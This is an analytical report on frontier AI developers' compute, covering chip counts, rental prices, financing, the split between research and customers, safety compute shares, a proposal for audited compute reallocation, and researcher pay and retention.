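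Epoch estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, probably added about 200,000. Since Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, it is plausible that its total was above one million.

Epoch's estimate for Anthropic includes the compute used when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, because Anthropic pays for it. That compute is roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. The OpenAI estimate leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could raise OpenAI's figure by as much as 25%. Counting both companies the same way would widen OpenAI's lead.

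SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published chip counts for Colossus. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running in December 2025. Epoch's documentation gives an estimate of 635,000 for the lab, slightly above the 615,000 in its September announcement.

### Owning chips and using them

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI. By the median estimates, about 1.1 million of the H100-equivalents Google had in operation served cloud customers who weren't using Gemini, and another 0.7 million ran advertising, search and other internal systems. OpenAI had no other large business using its chips.

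Because Google owns its compute, it still has choices that a developer that rents doesn't. It could give DeepMind some of the 0.7 million without breaking a contract, although its other products would suffer. The cloud customers' 1.1 million is harder to take back, at least until their contracts end. So a large technology firm's total is best read as an upper limit on what it could give its lab over several years, and is a poor guide to what the lab has now. Even the lab's own total overstates its research compute, since much of that total serves customers.

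The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI estimated that customers had bought about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were running, if installation took three months. The five developers would then have used about 38% of the world's working AI compute, with OpenAI and Anthropic using about 18%. If installation took six months, about 12 million were running, and the three developers other than Google and Meta used 30% rather than 22%. Either way, the five probably used less than half. Smaller developers, companies running freely available models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics probably used most of the rest.

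For now, this leaves the leaders room to grow faster than the industry by renting chips that others would have used. To illustrate how long that could last, Epoch considers two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. They would hold 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips and builds data centres.

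### Growth since the end of 2025

Epoch has no formal forecast of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute for the end of 2026, but spending figures show how fast it is growing. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

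Anthropic's compute spending has grown unevenly. Its reported cloud spending grew by a factor of only 2.7 between 2024 and 2025. It then spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and more than that in the following three months.

Spending is an imperfect measure of growth in computing capacity. Better chips normally provide more computation per dollar. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's power capacity tripled while its arithmetic capacity quadrupled. Higher rental prices for chips reduce the computation a dollar buys, and they had a substantial effect on Anthropic in 2026.

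Some of the new capacity is known. The Colossus 1 deal, signed in May, gave Anthropic about 280,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of Colossus 2. The Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. Colossus 1 and the Indiana expansion alone would bring Anthropic from 1.19 million to nearly 1.7 million, close to OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity has been growing too, and some outside forecasts put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

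SpaceXAI's position is less clear. Epoch calculates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and that the Colossus 1 deal left about 1.1 million of them for its own lab. Google was due to start renting about 280,000 more in October. Without further building, SpaceXAI would have had about 0.8 million left, only slightly more than at the end of 2025. However, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million by early 2027.

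### Signs of scarcity

The best evidence of a shortage is what developers pay to rent chips. A chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as newer ones replace it. One-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. By August 2025, SemiAnalysis found three-year contracts at $1.30. Rental prices began to rise in the first months of 2026, and Epoch reported in May that they were up by around 30% that year.

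Large buyers in a hurry seem to have paid far more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. Epoch presumes these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, for which SemiAnalysis found prices of $3.30 to $3.96 in August 2025. The contract may differ from those in the survey in length or in what it includes, so the threefold increase is only a rough estimate. But Google, the largest owner of compute, would be unlikely to pay this much if it could quickly install more of its own.

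Anthropic's accounts also show the cost of buying compute late. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from an amended filing that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute on short contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on its multi-year contracts.

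Anthropic had been deliberately cautious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that it was better to lose some customers for a while than to go bankrupt by overestimating demand, according to Tech Brew (2026). *The Compute Crunch*, by saanyaojha, describes a memo in which OpenAI called this a "strategic misstep". In hindsight OpenAI had a point, but few people would have lent or committed money on the assumption that Anthropic's revenue would reach $17.0 billion in the same quarter, as it did. A small operating loss seems tolerable given that Anthropic kept the option to stop.

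Developers have also restricted customers' use of their products. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic tightened limits at peak hours, Google restricted free access to Gemini 3, and OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute. These restrictions are weaker evidence of a compute shortage than prices are. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* notes that a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much, so a company that charges a flat $20 a month has to set limits at some point even when chips are plentiful.

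Estimates of token demand are harder to interpret. Tenfold growth in demand against 3.4-fold growth in supply makes a shortage look likely, but total capacity still appears to exceed use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input, compared with the 20 billion output tokens a second that the newest Nvidia chips could produce for short requests if they did nothing else.

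Chips could run short for long programming jobs. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the same chips could produce only about 500 million tokens a second. Epoch extrapolated from heavy use at Meta and Apple to all the world's programmers who use AI daily, and estimated that demand could be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Most of that range is above capacity, although many of those programmers work for companies that would not pay for such heavy use.

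Supply has since grown faster than the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for this kind of agentic work rose 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for plain arithmetic capacity. Newer chips read from memory and exchange data with one another faster, which long jobs need. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second and more than any of the five developers was using at the end of 2025. Once installed, these chips should ease the shortage, unless demand keeps growing tenfold.

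### Whether money will run out before chips

The companies that build most of the data centres are running out of spare cash. Epoch AI compared the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their spending on property and equipment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, cash flow grew by about 23% a year and spending by about 70%. If both trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it had already done so in the second quarter.

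On Epoch's trends, Oracle's capital spending had already overtaken its operating cash flow by mid-2026, and Amazon's was doing so then. Alphabet's would follow in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operations generated 30% more cash, The Next Web (2026) reports. All five firms remained profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. The firms can also raise money from investors, as Alphabet did by selling $85 billion of shares and Amazon did by selling bonds, according to The Decoder.

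Specialised labs have less cash and much larger plans relative to their size. Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments over about two decades, almost all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's figure is for planned compute spending, which is easier to cut than contractual commitments. It rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

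Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on AI compute, using Anthropic as its example. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors still provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme, much of it before revenue rose sharply.

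The largest part was $34.5 billion for TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money against Anthropic's promise to lease the TPUs for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the TPUs sold, and it must cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the main part of that $30 billion but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last.

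A further $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay.

This is good evidence that money was available, but much weaker evidence that lenders trusted Anthropic, because only $4.5 billion of the nearly $50 billion, about 9%, had no backing from Broadcom or Google. Both companies have good reason to help, since they sell more chips if Anthropic expands, but their guarantees have limits. Google's free cash flow is heading towards zero on Epoch's trend. An AI slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would probably also reduce the value of the machines that secure the loans, just when Google and Broadcom had losses of their own.

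The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, and a possible total cost of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. The executives on the panel it describes came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out compute and borrow heavily to build it. Finance may well be the tighter limit for such companies when no supplier guarantees their debt. High rental prices for compute can't settle the disagreement, because they could result from a shortage of either money to build data centres or chips to put in them.

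For Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, Epoch's view fits the evidence better. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In November it proposed to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $62 billion before costs (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic still pays extra for short-term chips despite having that much cash, so it is short of chips. OpenAI's revenue also grew quickly, from an annual rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later (Josh You and Lynette Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026).

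That could change quickly if spending keeps growing at the same rate. Leaving revenue aside, $131 billion would pay for more than three years of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, but only about 15 months if spending continued to quadruple each year. Across the industry, Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers have taken over most of the compute others now use, continued fourfold annual growth would require that sum to more than double each year. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

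## How developers divide compute between research and customers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to research and $1.8 billion to inference. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost only about $0.5 billion.

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI paid $2 billion for that research compute in 2024. Assuming three years would raise the total for training and research from $5 billion to $6 billion. The inference figure of $1.8 billion looks plausible, since it would leave a margin of around 50% on OpenAI's revenue of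 about $3.7 billion.

Epoch had to estimate the cost of the final runs. Its largest estimate was for GPT-4.5, which it assumes used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about $390 million. The top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research compute.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. Half of its reported cloud spending that year would be about $8 billion, or 60% more than it spent on research compute in 2024. Compute for customers would have grown about four and a half times.

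### Experiments and final runs

Besides final training runs, research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, to find out whether OpenAI was typical. Both Chinese companies had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

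| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Other research compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu therefore started from Epoch's estimates of the arithmetic needed to train each released model and converted them into dollars:

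$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{P \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

*F* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and *P* is the maximum number one chip can perform per second, about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for the Nvidia H800. The utilisation *u* is the fraction of that maximum the chip achieves in practice, and *p* is the rental price per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁴ operations at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million.

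Neither company disclosed its utilisation rate (*u*) or price (*p*), so Denain and Wu used ranges of 15% to 35% and $1.50 to $3. The same run costs from $1.2 million to $5.6 million, depending on the values chosen. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Each time, they applied one price and one utilisation rate to all the models, so errors in these inputs don't average out across models. They also matched each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, because a developer pays for most of the research before a release.

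The cost of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, is harder to estimate. This training consists largely of inference, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put its chip utilisation at 5% to 20% in their main text but at 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make this part of a final run about three times as expensive.

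Spending data also don't show how heavily the chips are used. Chips rented for experiments often sit idle while researchers fix a bug, restart a failed job or decide what to try next, whereas engineers work hard to keep every chip busy during a final run. If utilisation was twice as high in final runs as in other research, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI devoted to final runs would correspond to 17.5% of the computation, and MiniMax's 22.6% to 37%. Final runs would still account for a minority of the computation at both companies, but the difference matters when estimating a model's size from a budget.

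A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. It can read their papers, study their models or train on their models' answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the theory, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

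Even the MiniMax result depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu estimate that training one of them, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the research total still includes any spending on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high because its research total covers compute from outside suppliers but not the cost of its own machines.

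Data from three companies can't show whether followers need fewer experiments. A company's share for final runs could also be higher because it had less money for exploratory work or released more of what it trained. A more informative study would compare what a leader spent on all the research behind a given level of capability with what a follower later spent to reach it.

Cheap imitation matters for hedging because it makes waiting safer. In the earlier example of a firm choosing when to enter an uncertain market, halving a latecomer's cost from 10 to 5 would lower the prize it needs from 36.7 to 31.7. This assumes that the latecomer can get the chips and that selling a slightly older model is still a good business.

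### Anthropic's spending and its floor for research

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). An estimate based on the October prospectus puts the share spent on serving customers at less than a third, or under $3 billion. Revenue was $16.3 billion, at least $5.40 for each dollar of compute used to serve customers.

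In 2025, Anthropic seems to have used a smaller share of its compute to serve customers than OpenAI did. One likely reason is that many ChatGPT users pay nothing. The companies' figures also cover different periods and may classify costs differently, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic cares more about research.

Anthropic reports revenue per dollar of compute as a measure of efficiency. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) gives 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, up from just under 0.7 at the end of 2025. Sacra gives 1.72 for the third quarter, which Anthropic added to its filing in November.

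| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.4 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

(The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.)

As Sacra notes, this ratio is not a profit margin on serving customers, because the compute figure includes research. The ratio can rise because a developer uses more of its chips for customers, charges them more or serves them more efficiently. It fell in the third quarter partly because the expensive short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth had also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. These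 figures don't show whether Anthropic needed the extra chips mainly for customers or for research.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described how the company divides its compute in *Krishna Rao* (2026), an interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best published on May 13. He listed three uses: developing models, letting staff use those models in their own work, and serving customers. According to a machine transcript, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, he said there is "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even if that makes customers harder to serve. The interviewer asked whether each use got about a third, but Rao didn't give any shares in his answer.

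To divide the compute above the floor, teams explain what they would do with more of it and then discuss which use would bring the best return. Anthropic can move chips between uses fairly quickly. Rao said the compute its employees use could instead serve customers worth billions of dollars in revenue, but Anthropic keeps it for employees because it speeds up their research.

Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with a floor on research compute. It restricted customers at peak hours when compute was short, but still spent most of its compute budget on research in the first half of the year. Without a figure for the floor, though, outsiders can't tell whether it ever changed what Anthropic did. A floor set as a fixed amount would also protect a smaller share of the company's compute each year if the total kept growing.

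### Revenue now or a better model later

A rough calculation shows how much extra revenue a developer must expect from its next model to justify turning customers away. Let *R* be the compute used for research and *S* the compute used to serve customers. Current revenue is *v* a month, and the next model would add *Δ* a month. Suppose the developer moves a small amount of compute, *d*, from research to serving customers for *T* months.

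If customers are waiting and pay the usual price, the developer earns an extra (*d*/*S*) × *vT*. If the next model needs a fixed amount of research compute, the move delays it by (*d*/*R*) × *T* months, and each month of delay costs *Δ*. The developer should leave the compute in research if

$$\frac{\Delta}{v} > \frac{R}{S}$$

If a developer splits its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, its next model would have to at least double revenue. If customers use a third of the compute and research uses the rest, the model would have to triple revenue. That is demanding but not absurd for Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6 times its first-quarter revenue, though better models caused only part of that growth.

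The condition is probably too strict. Delaying one model also delays its successors, so *Δ* should include some of the growth they would bring. The customers a developer turns away, such as users of a free service, are also probably worth less than its average customer. Research can also reduce the cost of serving customers. Rao said that each recent version of Anthropic's Opus model processed tokens more efficiently than the one before, which also made reinforcement learning cheaper.

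The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of shifting compute from customers to research. Customers who can't get enough capacity may move to a rival and stay there, and a developer that loses revenue may find it harder to finance its next order of chips. More compute also doesn't always speed up a model's development, because researchers may be waiting for an idea or for the result of an experiment that takes weeks however many chips are free.

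Reserving a fixed minimum of compute for research makes sense partly because managers see lost sales immediately but can only guess how much a delayed model would cost the company. In a shortage, they would be tempted to take a little compute from research every week. A fixed minimum prevents that, but it can also protect research that isn't worth the compute it uses.

Developers' own use of AI makes it even harder to divide compute between research and customers. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured OpenAI researchers' use of AI programs that write and run code, valuing it at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Those prices probably exceed OpenAI's costs. Use can't keep doubling every month for long, since it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but even a few more doublings could take a noticeable amount of compute from customers or other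 experiments.

### The share for safety research

Safety research competes for the same chips, but no customer pays for its results. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided anything close to 20%.

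The promise was smaller than it sounded because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a developer's compute triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI also did not say publicly which projects would count, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development carried out by AI used about 12%. That week may not be typical, since one large training run could change the shares considerably.

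Six percent is still a lot of money. If Anthropic spent $6 billion on research compute in the first half of the year and safety's share was 6% throughout, safety research would have received $360 million, about as much as MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on all their research compute in a year. It is also hard to say what share would be enough, because some safety research, such as studying how a model represents a concept, may need careful people more than chips, while training a large model by a safer method could use as much compute as ordinary development.

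Anthropic released the estimate along with other indicators of how fast AI is developing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify such numbers. Anthropic expects the shares to change if developers agree to slow down, as Dario Amodei has proposed.

### A proposal for audited shares

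Developers that agreed to slow down would need a way to check one another. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 17, 2026) proposes that they move compute from capability research to other uses and publish audited figures. In its example, an agreement reduces capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and customers get 51%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

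The company would first log who ran each job on its chips, on which type of chip and for how long. For research jobs it would also keep the code and data, and for inference it would record the model and the number of tokens. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate how much compute stood idle, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the rest into capability work and everything else.

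Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the shares with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of the compute in that class really belonged to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. Readers could identify a misclassified project only if the company described it honestly and they could tell what the work was for.

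Deciding what counts as capability research is the hardest part. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and concede that they have no precise definition. By that standard, some of the 6% that Anthropic counts as safety might count as capability research. Misclassification would matter much more under an agreement. In the example with 20% for capability research and 51% for customers, 29% is left for everything else. If a third of that were actually capability research, the company would be doing about 1.5 times as much as it reported.

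Companies could also run research on machines outside the log, for example through a contractor. Some customers pay for a service under which the developer keeps no transcripts. An auditor could see how many tokens such an account used but not what they were for, so a developer might disguise its own research as customer use. Dean and Larsen believe that their basic method would not be reliable against this kind of evasion, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 20% for capability research might be using 26%.

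Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal consequences. Companies would first publish the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be punished for errors. That seems likely, although the threat of punishment would do less to stop a small group of employees hiding work from their managers.

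Limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research would not limit the amount of research, even if the shares were measured accurately. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3, but a developer whose total compute was quadrupling every year would return to its original amount of research compute in about ten months without exceeding the 20% limit. To hold research down for longer, an agreement would have to lower the share repeatedly or cap the compute itself. The same compute can also produce more progress each year as researchers find better methods, and counting chip-hours would not detect this.

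## Employment evidence: pay, moves and hiring deals

Better methods still come largely from people, and only a few hundred of them have directed training at the largest scale. Developers compete for these researchers with salaries, shares and promises of compute. Sometimes they pay a start-up hundreds of millions of dollars or more so that they can hire its best staff.

### Why so few people are worth so much

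Researchers call the many choices behind a model its "recipe". These include its size, its mix of data, the order of its training stages and many small tricks. Developers publish little about these choices, and least of all about the experiments that failed. Without someone who took part in those experiments and knows what to avoid, a company may have to pay to repeat them.

Training a large model is hard to learn outside the frontier developers, since no university can let a student practise on ten thousand chips. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese account of the hiring market, quotes a headhunter who thinks 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training run. A recruiter at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, recalled a 2024 list of recruitment targets with a few hundred names. Headhunters benefit from scarcity, so the estimate of 200 may be too low.

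A rough calculation shows why a developer might pay so much. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million. If a bad decision would waste a run that size, a researcher who earns $10 million a year covers that salary by making the decision 2.6 percentage points less likely. Most mistakes waste less than a whole run, because engineers save copies of the model during training and can go back to one. But the calculation leaves out the revenue a developer loses when its model is late.

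宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that buyers also bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. This applies the pre-emption argument to researchers instead of patents. The argument is weaker for researchers, because a researcher's old colleagues still know most of what he knew. 宁 expects the extra pay to last only while this kind of experience is the tightest bottleneck and buyers have cash to spend.

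The savings set an upper limit on what a developer should pay, but they don't show that any particular researcher is worth that much. Dozens of people work on a large run, and managers can't repeat the run without one of those people to see what would have gone wrong.

### Confirmed pay and rivals' claims

In 2025, when Meta was hiring for its new superintelligence lab, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making very large offers and called them cheap relative to the value such people create, according to 宁. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that Meta's technology chief and some of the recruits also denied it.

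Altman could make Meta look desperate by exaggerating its offers, while Meta had reason to understate them because thousands of its other engineers might have asked for the same pay. Meta almost certainly made some extremely large offers. Packages worth $100 million over several years are plausible, but there is no good evidence of a signing bonus that large.

Andrew Tulloch's case shows how much the reported value of a pay offer depends on what it includes. He had worked at Meta for 11 years before moving to OpenAI and then co-founding the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion, assuming the highest possible bonuses and a strong rise in Meta's shares. Tulloch refused, joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay, and announced his departure in September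 2026.

| Figure | Where it came from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses at Meta | OpenAI's chief executive | Meta denied it; an Anthropic co-founder confirmed very large offers |
| Up to $300 million over four years for top researchers | Press reports | Unconfirmed |
| Up to $1.5 billion for Tulloch | Wall Street Journal report | A maximum, in an offer he refused |
| $1.5 million average stock pay at OpenAI in 2025 | Financial data shown to investors | Consistent with OpenAI's audited revenue |

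The last row is the most useful because it covers a whole company. Fortune (2026) gives the average stock pay for OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees, which implies a total of about $6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that stock pay was 46.2% of revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) describes audited accounts that show revenue of $13.07 billion, 46.2% of which is also about $6 billion.

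OpenAI's biggest research bill that year was the $10.59 billion it paid Microsoft for research and development, probably in large part for compute. Its stock pay for all staff was more than half that amount. But the stock isn't a cash cost, and an average is a poor guide to how much the best-known researchers received. A fall in the share price would also cut the value of these packages without any decision by OpenAI.

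Rivals responded to Meta's offers with money and easier terms. In August 2025 OpenAI reportedly promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards of hundreds of thousands to several million dollars, spread over two years. It also changed its vesting rules, which determine when an employee owns the shares in a grant. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, explains that new staff at a start-up normally wait a year for the first quarter of their shares. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), OpenAI shortened the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. Musk's xAI had made a similar change in the summer.

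A researcher who is granted $6 million of shares over four years and leaves after 11 months would get nothing under the usual rule. If the shares vested monthly from the start, he would keep about $1.4 million. Monthly vesting makes joining less risky, but it also means he loses less money by leaving soon afterwards, so developers that use it to recruit people give them less financial reason to stay.

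OODA Loop reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. But Anthropic's staff have done very well from their shares. The company also matches employees' gifts to charity with its own stock, so those who planned to donate shares can give more to charity with each one. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the cost to shareholders. Anthropic also plans to issue employees a special class of stock that carries votes on a few matters but no claim on profits.

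Younger labs have the hardest time competing for staff. Fortune (2026) noted in January that they couldn't afford to pay many employees the cash salaries available at Meta, Google or OpenAI, even after raising enormous sums. Their founders may own shares that could be worth billions, but later recruits may reasonably prefer stock in a company that is already public or close to it.

### Measured moves and retention

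The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta (SignalFire, 2025). These recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, before the bidding of 2025. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11% of Anthropic's recruits leave each year, compared with about 18% of OpenAI's.

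SignalFire took its figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep up to date. The sample covers all employees, so a recruiter who leaves counts as much as a chief scientist. The Meta figure describes the whole company because Meta's AI staff have no separate employer page. Anthropic was also small when it hired these people. In a group of 200 recruits, the two-percentage-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind would amount to four people.

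SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire doesn't mention correcting for company size in its description of the method, and size could greatly affect these ratios. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, five would move to Anthropic for every one who went to DeepMind. Still, the difference in size would have to be very large to explain either ratio fully.

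For a newer dataset, the British firm Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

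| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still employed after two years, all staff (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Engineers hired per leaver, 2025 (SignalFire) | 2–3 | 2–3 | – | 2–3 |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired per leaver (Zeki) | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) |
| Research scientists hired per leaver in one year (People in AI) | – | – | – | 0.99 |

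The second row comes from SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), which gives Anthropic two to three hires per departure, compared with Zeki's 22. The last row comes from People in AI, a firm cited by 宁, which counted 778 research scientists joining Meta and 785 leaving. Zeki's ratio for Meta is three times as high. The sources use different job titles and periods, but gaps this wide suggest that none of the ratios is precise.

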